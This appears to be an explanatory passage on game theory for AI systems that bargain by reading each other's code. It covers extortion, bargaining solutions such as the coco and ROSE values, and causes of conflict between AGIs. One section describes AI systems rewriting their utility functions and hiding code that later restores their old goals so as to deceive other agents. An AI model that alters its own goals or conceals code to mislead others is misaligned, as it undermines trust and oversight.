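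Functional decision theory suggests a different solution. If many targets use the same decision procedure, each can treat its choice as settling what all of them do, so each refuses. DiGiovanni doubts that this kind of reasoning will coordinate AI systems' choices in bargaining. Two systems may endorse the same decision theory but describe the problem differently, consider different evidence, or approximate the ideal calculation in different ways. They may also have learned from encounters with different opponents. With such differences, their choices would be only weakly linked.

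### Refusal as a demand

DiGiovanni mainly objects to the assumption that the other side will adapt. A target that refuses unconditionally does so because a policy that depended on the threatener's would invite exploitation. The threatener can reason the same way. It may expect many targets to comply with a threat that doesn't depend on what they do, and so make its threat unconditional.

In the comments on DiGiovanni's post, one reader suggested that an agent might lower its demand after reading the other side's code and learning that it would reject anything too high. DiGiovanni replied that the same argument works in reverse, since the other side can also read the code of an agent committed to a high demand and could be the one to adapt.

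Updateless reasoning doesn't break the deadlock. DiGiovanni argues that if both agents ignore information about each other's commitments to protect their bargaining positions, they are effectively back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each should stand firm to the extent that it expects the other to yield, and nothing guarantees that their expectations match.

In the threat game, even a small mismatch between the owners' expectations can lead to harm. Suppose the target's owner is 70% sure that the threatener will back down if the target refuses. Refusing then loses 3 on average, while paying loses 4. The threatener's owner thinks there is a 30% chance that the target will pay, so threatening gains 0.5 on average. Both choices are sensible given the owners' beliefs, and neither owner is close to certain. The target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and together they lose 11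 units.

A refusal policy can also hide an ordinary demand. An owner who counts any offer below 11 of 12 units as extortion can say their program merely refuses extortion, although it behaves exactly like the greedy responder in the ultimatum game. A borrower could say the same of a program that refuses to repay a loan under threat of legal action. Refusal protects a target's existing position only if both sides agree on what that position is.

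DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to treating a fair or updateless policy as a guarantee that they will. He also warns that insisting on fair terms against everyone is risky if some agents may already have committed to high demands. This means that the value of refusing depends on how many threateners respond to it, which decision theory alone can't determine. The warning doesn't show that giving in is better.

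### Changing what an agent wants

An agent can also resist extortion by changing its goals so that it no longer wants to pay. Economists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI system could change its utility function to assign a much lower number to giving in to blackmail, and let potential blackmailers see the change.

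Suppose the target in the threat game changes its utility function to subtract a further 7 whenever it pays. Paying a committed threatener then counts as −11, so the target's best reply is to refuse. A selective threatener that can see this does not threaten the target, which then gets 0 instead of −4 by its original utility function.

Schwarz makes a similar suggestion in defence of causal decision theory. Someone with a strong sense of pride may prefer to ruin a blackmailer even if doing so also does them great harm, so blackmailers have good reason to leave them alone. He thinks evolution could have produced this motive in people, without any need for functional decision theory.

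Miller and colleagues give three conditions that usually have to hold before an AI system would make such a change. It must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe at least part of its utility function. It could meet the last condition by showing its code. Several systems that wanted to keep the rest of their code private could submit all of it to a program that reveals only their utility functions.

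A penalty of 7 is too small if the threatener can raise the harm from 10 to 12, because paying then yields −11 and refusing yields −12. A very large penalty prevents this, but it also makes the agent refuse when refusing can't deter anyone, whereas functional decision theory would recommend paying if the threatener made too many mistakes. If the agent's definition of blackmail is too broad, the penalty also stops it from making worthwhile trades.

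An AI system might want protection even from threats that are almost certainly empty. In a problem called Pascal's mugging, someone threatens so much harm that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it seems to justify paying. Miller and colleagues suggest that a system could stop caring about the unlikely disasters these threats rely on, or start to value revenge against anyone who makes such threats.

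Threateners can use the same technique. A threat works best if the target believes the threatener will do harm if refused and won't if paid. An AI system could make both parts credible by giving itself a large loss of utility from breaking its word. If such a threatener meets a target that is committed to not paying, the threatener carries out the harm. Miller and colleagues describe the equivalent result in bargaining, where two agents that each need at least 80% of the money get nothing.

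Other agents may also doubt that the change is permanent. A system could hide code that later restores its old utility function, so that it benefits from seeming unable to pay without living with the consequences. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to watch for this. They also expect the changed system to search itself for such code, because its new goals give it a reason to prevent the reversal. Both the suspicion and the effort of searching make the change less valuable.

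A threatener could even demand that the target change its goals. In one example, an AI system that wants only paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants only thumbtacks, and both change their utility functions to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a more powerful system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both agree, because by their current values the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The paperclip system has agreed to two changes, each of which looked like an improvement at the time, and now opposes its original goal.

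When it made the first change, it could have protected itself by adding a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original utility function. Miller and colleagues note that such rules can make allies suspicious. The thumbtack system has less reason to trust a partner whose old goals still determine which changes it will accept.

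## How the power to harm shifts a bargain

A threat can change the terms of an agreement even if nobody carries it out or mentions it. Each side compares an offer with what it would get if negotiations failed, so a side that can make failure worse for the other can get better terms. Game theorists have formulas for how much better. Each formula selects one of the many divisions that programs can sustain, while the folk theorem does not select among them.

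### Nash's model

A bargaining problem has a disagreement point, the payoffs that result if bargaining fails. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash proposed that the players should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over that point. If two players divide 12 units and each gets nothing without a deal, the product is largest at 6 each. If one of them would get 2 units without a deal, that player gets 7 and the other 5.

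The Nash bargaining solution is the only rule that always selects an efficient outcome, treats players in identical positions alike, does not depend on the units in which each player measures payoffs, and selects the same outcome when someone removes options the players would not have chosen. Critics dispute the last condition because a player might use an extreme option as a bargaining chip, offering to drop it if the other side drops one too.

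Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases in which the players can threaten each other. The model has two stages:

1. Each player commits to a threat, the strategy they will play if there is no agreement.
2. The two threats together set the disagreement point, and the Nash bargaining solution divides the gains from agreeing.

In the threat game, suppose the threatener commits to harm and the target commits to not paying. The disagreement point is then −1 for the threatener and −10 for the target. Without harm, their payoffs add up to 0, so an agreement saves them 11 units. Each gets half of that on top of the disagreement payoff, which gives the threatener 4.5 and the target −4.5. If the threatener couldn't do harm, the disagreement point would be 0, 0 and the target would pay nothing. (The target can hand over only 4 units within the game, so the last half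 unit has to be a side payment.)

The model relies on commitment, which a program can provide if the target can read it.

### The coco value

The calculation is simple if the players can pay each other in something that both value equally, such as money. Economists call this transferable utility. Let M be the highest total the players can reach together, and let d₁ and d₂ be their disagreement payoffs. Agreeing gains them M − d₁ − d₂, and each gets half:

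player 1's payoff = d₁ + (M − d₁ − d₂)/2 = M/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

Player 1 therefore wants a threat that makes d₁ − d₂ as large as possible, and player 2 wants one that makes it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game. If its value to player 1 is V, player 1 gets M/2 + V/2 and player 2 gets M/2 − V/2.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call this result the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive". They show that Nash's solution and the other major theories of bargaining with threats give this value when two players know the payoffs and can make side payments. The name comes from splitting the game into two parts. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) describes these as a team game, where both players get the average of their payoffs, and a zero-sum game, where each gets half the difference.

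For the threat game, the table gives the threatener's payoff minus the target's.

| | Target does not pay | Target pays |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0 | 8 |
| Harm | 9 | 17 |

The threatener does better in this contest by harming, whatever the target does, and the target does better by not paying. The contest's value is 9, and since M is 0, the threatener gets half of that, 4.5.

In Chicken, the difference in payoffs is 0 if both drivers do the same thing, and a driver who dares while the other swerves is ahead by 4. Both therefore threaten to dare, and the value is 0. The highest total payoff is 6, which the drivers split equally because the value is 0, so each gets 3. The next table gives the results for all four games.

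| Game | Highest total | Value of the difference game | Coco value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| Chicken | 6 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| Ultimatum | 12 | 0 | 6, 6 |
| Threat game | 0 | 9 | 4.5, −4.5 |

In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between the airport, with 40 customers a day, and the beach, with 100. If they choose the same place, they split the customers. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2. They earn the most together, $240, if the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. If they can't agree, both go to the beach and earn $50 and $100. The coco value splits the extra $90 equally, for payoffs of $95 and $145, so the second seller pays the first $55 to stay away from the beach.

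### What the formula rewards

In the threat game, the threatener's payoff is half the harm it could do to the target minus half of what it would lose by doing that harm. If it would lose 1, raising the harm from 10 to 20 would raise its payoff from 4.5 to 9.5, although no harm takes place in either case. If it would lose more than the target, it would gain nothing from the threat. The folk theorem does not take the threatener's loss into account.

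Kalai and Kalai regard this sensitivity to the threatener's own losses as an advantage over an older method, which starts from each player's security level and splits the remaining gains equally. The security levels in the threat game are 0 for the threatener and −10 for the other player, so the older method would give the threatener 5, however much it would lose by doing harm.

They also prove that the coco value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions. One is that a player never gains by losing an option. To defend it, they describe two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise both get 0. The coco value gives each of them 3, with one watering the lawn and the other paying 2.

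Suppose the second neighbour's sprinkler breaks. The first neighbour would rather water the lawn for a payoff of 1 than leave it dry, so the second could refuse to negotiate and expect 5. But if a broken sprinkler were worth 5, both neighbours would want to break theirs first. The first neighbour could also respond by leaving the gardener an irrevocable instruction to water only if the second pays $4. Kalai and Kalai conclude that a fair value has to balance such competing commitments, and the coco value remains 3 each. They add that this split would seem unfair if the first neighbour owned the lawn and the second merely enjoyed looking at it.

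The same condition also rewards people for acquiring new ways to do harm. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous forum author Diffractor considers a player who gains an action that costs them nothing and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the coco value, the other player owes them $500 for not using it. Anyone who expects others to bargain by this rule therefore has a reason to develop weapons, even if they never intend to use them.

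Diffractor therefore rejects the condition that extra options never hurt a player. In Chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel gets a payoff of 5, because any sensible opponent will swerve. Fitting a steering wheel gives the driver another option, and the opponent can then demand that the driver sometimes swerve.

### Fallbacks that nobody would regret

In Nash's model, the threatener chooses harm only because it expects the target to give in. If the talks sometimes failed, it would wish it had committed to something else. Diffractor's first proposal was therefore to allow only disagreement points in which each side's action is its best reply to the other's, and then to split the gains from agreement equally. The players may use a shared random signal to coordinate these actions, which makes the disagreement point a correlated equilibrium.

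This works in the threat game because doing no harm and not paying are the players' dominant strategies, so the only possible fallback is 0, 0 and the target pays nothing. It doesn't settle Chicken, where each driver can name the equilibrium in which they dare and the other swerves. Those fallbacks give 5, 1 and 1, 5, which are already efficient, so the players would be arguing about the fallback instead of the agreement. Diffractor acknowledges this problem.

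One reader objected that threatening policies are hard to rule out as unrealistic, because a player who is free to choose any policy may have good reason to choose a threatening one. The reader also noted that players would have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. In the threat game, if the threatener came to enjoy doing harm by more than the 1 unit it loses by doing it, harm would be its best reply, and the disagreement point in the original payoffs would again be −1, −10.

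### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed a second solution, the ROSE value. The name stands for "Random-Order Surplus Extraction". For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. One player goes first and commits to a strategy. The second player can see the odds of each action, but not which one will occur.
2. The first player pays the second to respond in the way that gives the highest total. The payment has to leave the second player with at least what they would get by ignoring the offer and making their own best reply. The first player keeps the rest and chooses the strategy that makes this amount largest.
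3. The second player then proposes the best outcome available in the whole game. They guarantee the first player the amount from step 2 and keep whatever remains.
4. The ROSE value is each player's average payoff over the two possible orders.

If the second hot-dog seller goes first and commits to the beach, the first seller could earn $50 by going there too or $40 at the airport, so a $10 payment is enough to send them to the airport. The second seller keeps $190 and the first has $50. If the first seller goes first, they do best by committing to the beach and paying the second seller $20 to go to the airport, which leaves the first with $80. The second seller then proposes the better arrangement worth $240, guarantees the first their $80, and keeps $160. Averaging the two orders gives the first seller $65 and the second $175.

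In Chicken, whoever goes first dares and gets 5 while the other swerves and gets 1, so each player averages 3 across the two orders. In the threat game, going first doesn't help the threatener. If it commits to harm, the target has no reason to pay, since the harm will happen either way, and the threatener gets −1. It does better by committing to no harm, which gets it 0. If the target goes first, it commits to not paying, and the threatener's best reply is to do no harm. Both players get 0 in either order, so the ROSE value is 0, 0.

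Diffractor proves that the ROSE value of any game stays the same if every player is given buttons that destroy any amount of another player's payoff, up to a fixed limit. This holds whatever the limits are. Pressing a button doesn't reduce the player's own payoff, and it can be combined with any other action. The first player can extract the difference between the highest total and what the victim could get from their own best reply. Pressing a button lowers both by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change.

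The table compares the two rules. In the second row, the first driver has a button that costs the other driver 100.

| Game | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Chicken with a button | 53, −47 | 3, 3 |
| Hot-dog sellers | 95, 145 | 65, 175 |
| Threat game | 4.5, −4.5 | 0, 0 |

The ROSE value also gives every player at least their security level, and it never changes abruptly when payoffs change slightly. It often does not depend on what happens if bargaining fails. Suppose the responder in the ultimatum game also lost 100 units by rejecting an offer. The coco value would then give the proposer all 12 units, but the ROSE value would still give each player 6. According to Diffractor, failure should matter only by limiting how much the other side can ask for, since a player can always walk away from terms worse than no deal.

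The hot-dog example shows that a rule that removes threats can still favor one player in other ways. Each seller prefers the beach whatever the other does, so going there isn't a bluff. The ROSE value gives the second seller $30 more than the coco value does, and the first seller $30 less, because the second seller keeps $190 when going first, while the first seller keeps only $80 when going first.

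### The baker's profit

One reader tested the rule on a baker who has already made some bread and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The baker doesn't mind which, so under the ROSE value the customer should pay one cent. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit.

If the bread is worth $4 to the customer, the coco value gives each of them $2. The baker gets $2 for being able to throw the bread away, which the coco value counts as a threat. The ROSE value doesn't change in response to that threat, or to a button that destroys $4 of the customer's payoff. As with extortion, you can't tell from the payoffs alone whether the baker is withholding a benefit or doing harm.

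The reader suggested a partial answer: bargain before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, a customer who is certain to want the bread could commit to paying $1.01. A customer with a 50% chance of wanting it could commit to paying $2.02 if they want it. These payments cover the baker's costs but leave almost no profit.

### Threats that depend on the answer

Diffractor calls the ROSE value threat-resistant rather than threat-proof because the result about buttons covers only unconditional harm. A conditional threat does harm only if the target refuses to comply, which changes the calculation.

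Suppose the threatener had a third action in the threat game, "harm unless the target pays". If the threatener goes first and commits to this action, the target's best reply is to pay 4, so the threatener gets 4. If the target goes first, it still commits to not paying, and the threatener gets 0. The threatener's average over the two orders is 2, so the ROSE value becomes (2, −2) and the target now owes something.

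This is still less than the 4.5 under the coco value, and raising the harm from 10 to 1,000 would not increase it. As Diffractor says, conditional threats are worth making in proportion to what the threatener can get from them, not to the damage. But the harm stops mattering here only because the target has just 4 units to hand over. If it could hand over more, a worse harm would let the threatener demand more.

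The same kind of action solves the baker's problem in the bread example. If the baker can commit to handing over the bread only to a customer who pays $4, the ROSE value is $2 each. A conditional action raises both the baker's payoff and the extorter's from 0 to 2. Another reader noted more generally that conditional threats are hard to distinguish from conditional rewards.

A third reader doubted that a rule should resist all conditional threats. If a burglar can take someone's gold and the owner can defend it, the owner's readiness to fight back is also a conditional threat, and the burglar shouldn't be able to ignore it. The ROSE value doesn't distinguish this kind of deterrence from extortion.

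The gap is serious for program games because a program that harms any target that won't pay is such a conditional threat. The target's owner can apply the ROSE value to the base game, whose only actions are to harm or not, and conclude that the target owes nothing, while the threatener's owner can apply it to a game that includes the conditional action and get a payment of 2.

Diffractor later reported a rule that seemed to avoid conditional threats, but then found that it was vulnerable to them too. An update described another candidate that provably avoids them, though there was still much to check.

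### More than one answer

The ROSE value gives a single division when the players can pay each other. When they have no common currency, Diffractor's method takes an efficient outcome and treats the rate at which one player's payoff trades off against the other's there as an exchange rate. It then calculates the division as if the players had money, and the outcome qualifies if the calculation leads back to it. Several outcomes can qualify in the same game, and each player may prefer a different one.

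Diffractor suggests a further round of bargaining over which of these outcomes to choose. All of them are at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who gets their way, so each round should narrow the disagreement, though Diffractor hasn't proved that it would. Another reader pointed out that an obstinate player could still threaten to destroy everything to get its way on the last small difference.

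The theory has other gaps. Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only rule with certain attractive properties in a simple case, where one player can only pay. For two players with several actions each, Diffractor's proof relies on conditions that are less obviously desirable. No one has proved that a suitable outcome always exists when the players can't pay each other. Diffractor also has no argument that rational agents would arrive at this rule from more basic principles.

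Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, study a value for any number of players that, like the coco value, accounts for the players' ability to threaten one another. They note that economists have rarely applied it, partly because its older definition is hard to compute.

### A standard for refusing programs

A program that refuses extortion can use a rule like the ROSE value to determine which demands to reject. In the base threat game, the rule gives the target 0, so the target's program should reject every demand for payment. The rule gives the responder 6 of the 12 units in the base ultimatum game, which supplies the fair share that Yudkowsky's graded rule requires but doesn't define. An owner could publish the rule along with the program so that others could work out in advance which offers the program would accept.

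The threatener's owner can just as easily publish a program that uses the coco value and demands 4.5. Each owner can cite a uniqueness proof, but the proofs start from different conditions, and each owner has reason to prefer the conditions that favour them. Kalai and Kalai present the coco value as a natural focal point for players who want to agree. In the voluntary arbitration schemes they describe, a player may always decline to take part.

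If the two programs meet, the target refuses and the threatener does harm. The threatener's owner would give up the chance of 4.5 units by adopting the target's standard. The owner loses 1 unit each time a target refuses, so demanding the 4.5 is profitable if more than about 18% of targets give in.

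## When punishment is carried out

When a threat fails in the threat game, the threatener loses 1 and the target loses 10, so both do worse than if the threatener had done nothing. Rational owners can still submit programs that end up doing this harm, even though the threatener's program can detect from the target's code that it won't pay, and so should be able to avoid the loss. This happens for several reasons, and greater transparency removes only some of them.

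### A deal that both sides would prefer

Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two countries dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each country, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

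More generally, suppose country A would win a war with probability p, and A and B would suffer losses from fighting worth shares a and b of the prize. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + b. As long as fighting causes some loss, the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake, there are always deals that both prefer to war.

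Both countries in the example expect to gain $30 by fighting, but both would do better with an even split. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from agreeing on one. Fearon finds two answers convincing. The sides may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. He is less convinced by a third answer, that some prizes can't be divided, because the sides could usually add money, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts.

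### Six causes of costly conflict

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) study conflict between AGIs, meaning AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. Their taxonomy of causes builds on Fearon's. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome.

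Some causes can produce conflict even in equilibrium, when each side knows the other's strategy, apart from any private information, and makes its best reply. The remaining causes require at least one side to be unsure or wrong about what the other will do.

| Cause | Compatible with equilibrium? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that a side can't or won't disclose | Yes | A threatener can't tell which targets have little to lose |
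| Inability to commit to peace | Yes | A country attacks a neighbour that will soon be stronger |
| A prize that the sides can neither divide nor allocate at random | Yes | Two countries fight over a holy site |
| Playing an inefficient equilibrium when a better one exists | Yes | Two drivers each dare one time in six |
| Miscoordination | No | Two drivers dare because each expects the other to swerve |
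| Fear that the other side punishes cooperation | No | A player always defects, although a conditional program might have won cooperation |

Clifton argues informally that the list is complete, apart from a few implausible cases. The argument starts from the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which implies that some equilibrium is efficient if the players have no private information, can make conditional commitments and can toss a joint coin. A game in which every equilibrium involves conflict must therefore fail at least one of these three conditions. Even if an efficient equilibrium exists, the players may play a worse one or no equilibrium at all.

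Countries can make credible commitments through programs that both sides can read, as long as the code binds its owner. The rising neighbour could submit a program that compensates the weaker country later, so the weaker country would have no reason to attack now. Two countries could also draw lots for the holy site and use programs to bind the loser to the result. Without that commitment, the loser would have no reason to give up the site. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem and not a separate explanation of war.

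A threatener may also simply want to do harm. Suppose the threatener in the threat game values each unit the target loses at s units of its own. If s is above 1/10, the harm is worth more to it than the 1 unit it loses, so it would do harm even with no hope of payment. The target could still buy it off with 4 units until s reaches 5/6, above which the threatener prefers harming the target to taking the payment. Reading the threatener's code would reveal this preference but would not produce a deal. Clifton considers such extreme spite unlikely, but milder spite makes the other causes worse because it shrinks the range of deals that both sides prefer to conflict.

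### Targets with less to lose

Suppose that a share r of the targets in the threat game are hardy and lose only 3 from the harm, while the rest are vulnerable and lose 10. Vulnerable targets pay the 4 demanded, but hardy targets refuse because they would lose more by paying. Only a target's owner knows which kind it is.

A threatener that harms every target that doesn't pay gains 4 from each vulnerable target and loses 1 on each hardy one. If r is the share of hardy targets, its average gain per target is 4(1 − r) − r, or 4 − 5r, which is positive when r is below 4/5. If three targets in ten are hardy, the threatener averages 2.5 and harms those three.

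The threatener's program can tell from a hardy target's code that the target will refuse, but it can't spare the target for that reason, because the code doesn't show how much the target would lose if punished. If the program spared refusers, the owners of vulnerable targets would submit refusing programs too, and nobody would pay. Game theorists call the punishment of hardy targets "punishment on the path of play" because it happens even when everyone follows their equilibrium strategy.

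For this to be an equilibrium, the vulnerable targets' programs must pay only a threatener that harms every refuser. If they paid regardless, the threatener could stop harming refusers and still collect the money. The peaceful equilibrium, in which the threatener never does harm and no target pays, also still exists.

So far the demand has been fixed at 4. A threatener that could ask for slightly less than 3 would collect it from every target and never have to do harm. Demanding 4 and harming the targets that refuse is better for the threatener only if fewer than one target in five is hardy. Fearon describes the same trade-off for states. A state that seizes more territory gains more if its opponent gives way, but runs a greater risk of war. Under broad conditions, the state's best choice includes some risk of war.

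Someone who knew r could predict how often the harm would occur but not in which encounters. *War Is in the Error Term* makes a similar criticism of Fearon's account. Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

Clifton warns that making commitments more credible could increase the total losses from conflict by encouraging more threats. In the threat game, for example, a threatener that can't commit never harms its target, because doing so would lower its own payoff by 1 unit, but a threatener that can commit harms three targets in ten.

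### Why announcements fail and proof can succeed

A hardy target would like the threatener to know it is hardy, but a vulnerable target has reason to claim the same. Fearon shows that in his model of two states, announcements that don't themselves affect payoffs don't change the risk of war, provided that the state making the demand doesn't choose it at random. If one announcement led to a smaller demand, every opponent would make it, so it would carry no information.

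Germany dismissed Russian warnings in July 1914 on these grounds. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

An announcement becomes believable if a bluffer would lose too much by making it. In the threat game, accepting a risk of harm achieves this better than paying a fee. With a 40% risk, a vulnerable target loses 4 on average and a hardy one only 1.2. A fee fails because a vulnerable target would pay up to 4 to pass as hardy, while a hardy target would pay only up to 3 to avoid the harm. But a target that proves its hardiness by accepting risk sometimes suffers the harm it was trying to avoid. Fearon similarly argues that mobilising troops can show resolve precisely because it creates a real danger of war,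 and that it may even raise the overall risk.

A target that can show directly what it would lose doesn't have to suffer the punishment to prove it. A threatener gains nothing by threatening a target that has proved it will lose only 3, so it can leave that target alone. This added transparency ends the harm from punishment, but vulnerable targets can't produce such a proof and keep paying the extortioner.

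The same reasoning can lead everyone to disclose when there are many degrees of toughness. The toughest players disclose first, because opponents then give in to them. The next toughest would now be grouped with weaker players if they stayed silent, so they disclose too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until opponents take silence as a sign of weakness.

### Disclosing a secret on condition

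Unraveling can fail if proving one fact also reveals another. Fearon notes that states hide their military strengths partly because disclosing them would make them less useful in a war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which a country would be worse off if it let inspectors in.

Country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory, and country 2 can accept or fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 won't launch a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. But inspectors sent to assess the army would also discover the weak point.

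If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and country 2 fights if its army is strong. Country 2 could prove its strength by letting the inspectors in, but country 1 would then know where to attack. So country 2 keeps the information private and the war still happens, even though country 2 could disclose everything.

The remedy is a program that discloses its owner's information only to a suitable program. It follows two rules:

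1. **Disclosure.** Reveal the information to another program only if that program is the expected one, which reveals its own information in return and plays its part in the agreed plan.
2. **Action.** If every program is the expected one, use the disclosed information to choose the agreed action. Otherwise, punish whoever submitted something else, without telling them anything.

Country 2's program would reveal the army's strength and the weak point only to a program that is bound not to attack that point. The two programs could then settle the dispute with a lottery that gives each country the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war, as Clifton suggests for a similar case.

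DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such programs. The programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player, whatever that player's private information, at least as much as they could expect under the worst punishment. The punishers may pool their own information, but they keep it from the player they are punishing. An earlier theorem by Forges covers players who can't prove what they know, so it also requires that nobody gain by lying. In some games, no efficient outcome meets that requirement, which is unnecessary when players can prove what they know.

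The theorem requires strong assumptions: nobody can fake a disclosure, the players start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of private information is, and they have a random signal that everyone can observe and trust. Like Tennenholtz's theorem, it shows that an efficient equilibrium exists but not that the owners will choose it. In one efficient equilibrium of the threat game, vulnerable targets pay 4, hardy targets pay nothing, and neither is harmed.

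The programs in the theorem recognise only exact matches, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version that builds on Oesterheld's design. It runs the other programs to check whether they disclose their information and play the agreed actions. Like Oesterheld's, it occasionally cooperates without completing its checks, but a shared random signal makes all copies do this together. The signal doesn't reveal whether a program is running in a simulation.

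This version is only approximately an equilibrium, because an owner can gain a little from the unchecked cooperation. If unchecked cooperation happens with probability 1/100, an owner can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game by switching programs.

Reading a program's code may also reveal its owner's private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the owner's strategy and private information in separate modules. Alternatively, AI systems could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other's full code. The copies would report back only their chosen actions and any information the programs had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it. Each side would still need evidence that the code it had inspected was the code that would run. Developers who work separately may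 also build systems that can't understand each other's commitments.

### Random choices that nobody can read in advance

The threatener described above harms every refuser, but it could collect the same payments with less harm. A vulnerable target does better by paying 4 than by facing a more than 40% chance of losing 10, so a program that harms each refuser with 41% probability still collects from every vulnerable target. If three targets in ten are hardy, this change raises the threatener's average payoff from 2.5 to about 2.68 and reduces a hardy target's average loss from 3 to 1.23.

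This works only if the target's program can't read the result of the random draw. If the threatener's code already contained the result, a vulnerable target would pay when harm was coming and refuse the other 59% of the time. The threatener's code has to show the odds but make the draw only after the target's program has read the code.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. An owner can submit a program that picks each action with probability 1/3 when the game is played. Someone who reads its odds learns nothing useful. The owner could instead choose at random among three programs, each of which always plays a different action. The overall odds are the same, but anyone who reads the submitted program knows how to beat it. The first program also loses every time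 if its opponent can predict its random numbers.

In Chicken, two programs that can read each other's code perfectly may still crash if they choose their moves at random, because the code doesn't reveal how a random draw will turn out. If both ignore each other's code and play the randomised equilibrium, in which each dares with probability 1/6, they crash in one of every 36 encounters on average.

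If one program could read the other's draw, it would swerve whenever the other was about to dare and dare whenever the other was about to swerve, so they would never crash. The program that read the draw would average 4⅓ and the other 1⅔. But the owner of the program being read could then get 5 by submitting one that always dares, which amounts to a demand that the other program swerve.

The two drivers could avoid the crash without seeing each other's draws by submitting matching programs that swerve, for a payoff of 3 each. They crash because they have settled on an inefficient equilibrium when a better one was available, which Clifton considers unlikely between rational agents. But transparency doesn't rule it out. The folk theorem also allows the equilibrium in which the target pays and the threatener still does harm half the time.

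Showing only the odds can also let a player cheat a calculated amount of the time. In Kovařík and colleagues' variant of the earlier trust game, Alice can inspect only the odds. If Bob's robot cooperates, each of them gains $20,000. Otherwise, it takes her $100,000. A robot that cooperates 84% of the time is just worth trusting, so Bob has no reason to submit one that cooperates more often. Alice then gains too little from trusting it to cover the cost of inspection, so she doesn't inspect. But without inspection, Bob's robot would steal every time, so Alice refuses to lend.

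Inspection works better if Alice can also lend on safer but less profitable terms. Bob then has to cooperate about 88% of the time to get her full trust, which leaves her enough profit to make inspection worthwhile if it is cheap. The robot still steals from her in some cases, and she knowingly accepts this risk.

Hidden draws help when an agent needs privacy. In the earlier example of the business with a password, reading the odds doesn't reveal which password was drawn. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, learning only the odds leads to better results than learning the exact choice.

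### When each side expects the other to yield

Conflict can also occur when there is no private information about payoffs and nobody randomises. DiGiovanni and colleagues demonstrate this with the Scheduling Game, in which two people send AI assistants to agree on a time for a meeting. The people meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| What the assistants choose | First owner gets | Second owner gets |
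|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

The first owner prefers slot 1 and the second prefers slot 2. Each owner considers two programs. The stubborn program always chooses its owner's favourite slot. The flexible program does the same unless the other program's text exactly matches the stubborn program's, in which case it chooses the other owner's favourite. The next table shows the results, with the first owner choosing the row.

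| | Stubborn | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Flexible | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The flexible program seems sensible because it makes a demand but avoids a clash with a stubborn opponent. However, an owner who expects to face it does best by submitting the stubborn program and getting 3. If both owners reason this way, both submit stubborn programs, the assistants choose different slots, and each owner gets 0.

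Neither owner has to be very confident that the other will give way to prefer the stubborn program. Suppose the first owner thinks the second will submit the flexible program with probability q and the stubborn one otherwise. The stubborn program then earns 3q on average, while always choosing slot 2 earns 1 for certain, so the stubborn program is better if q is above 1/3. A more sophisticated program can't earn 3 against the flexible program and 1 against the stubborn one, because the flexible program gives way only to the exact text of the stubborn one.

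Daring in Chicken requires more confidence because the loss from a crash is larger. It is the better choice only if the other driver swerves with probability above 5/6. If each driver believes the other is that likely to swerve, both can submit "always dare", and each gets −9.

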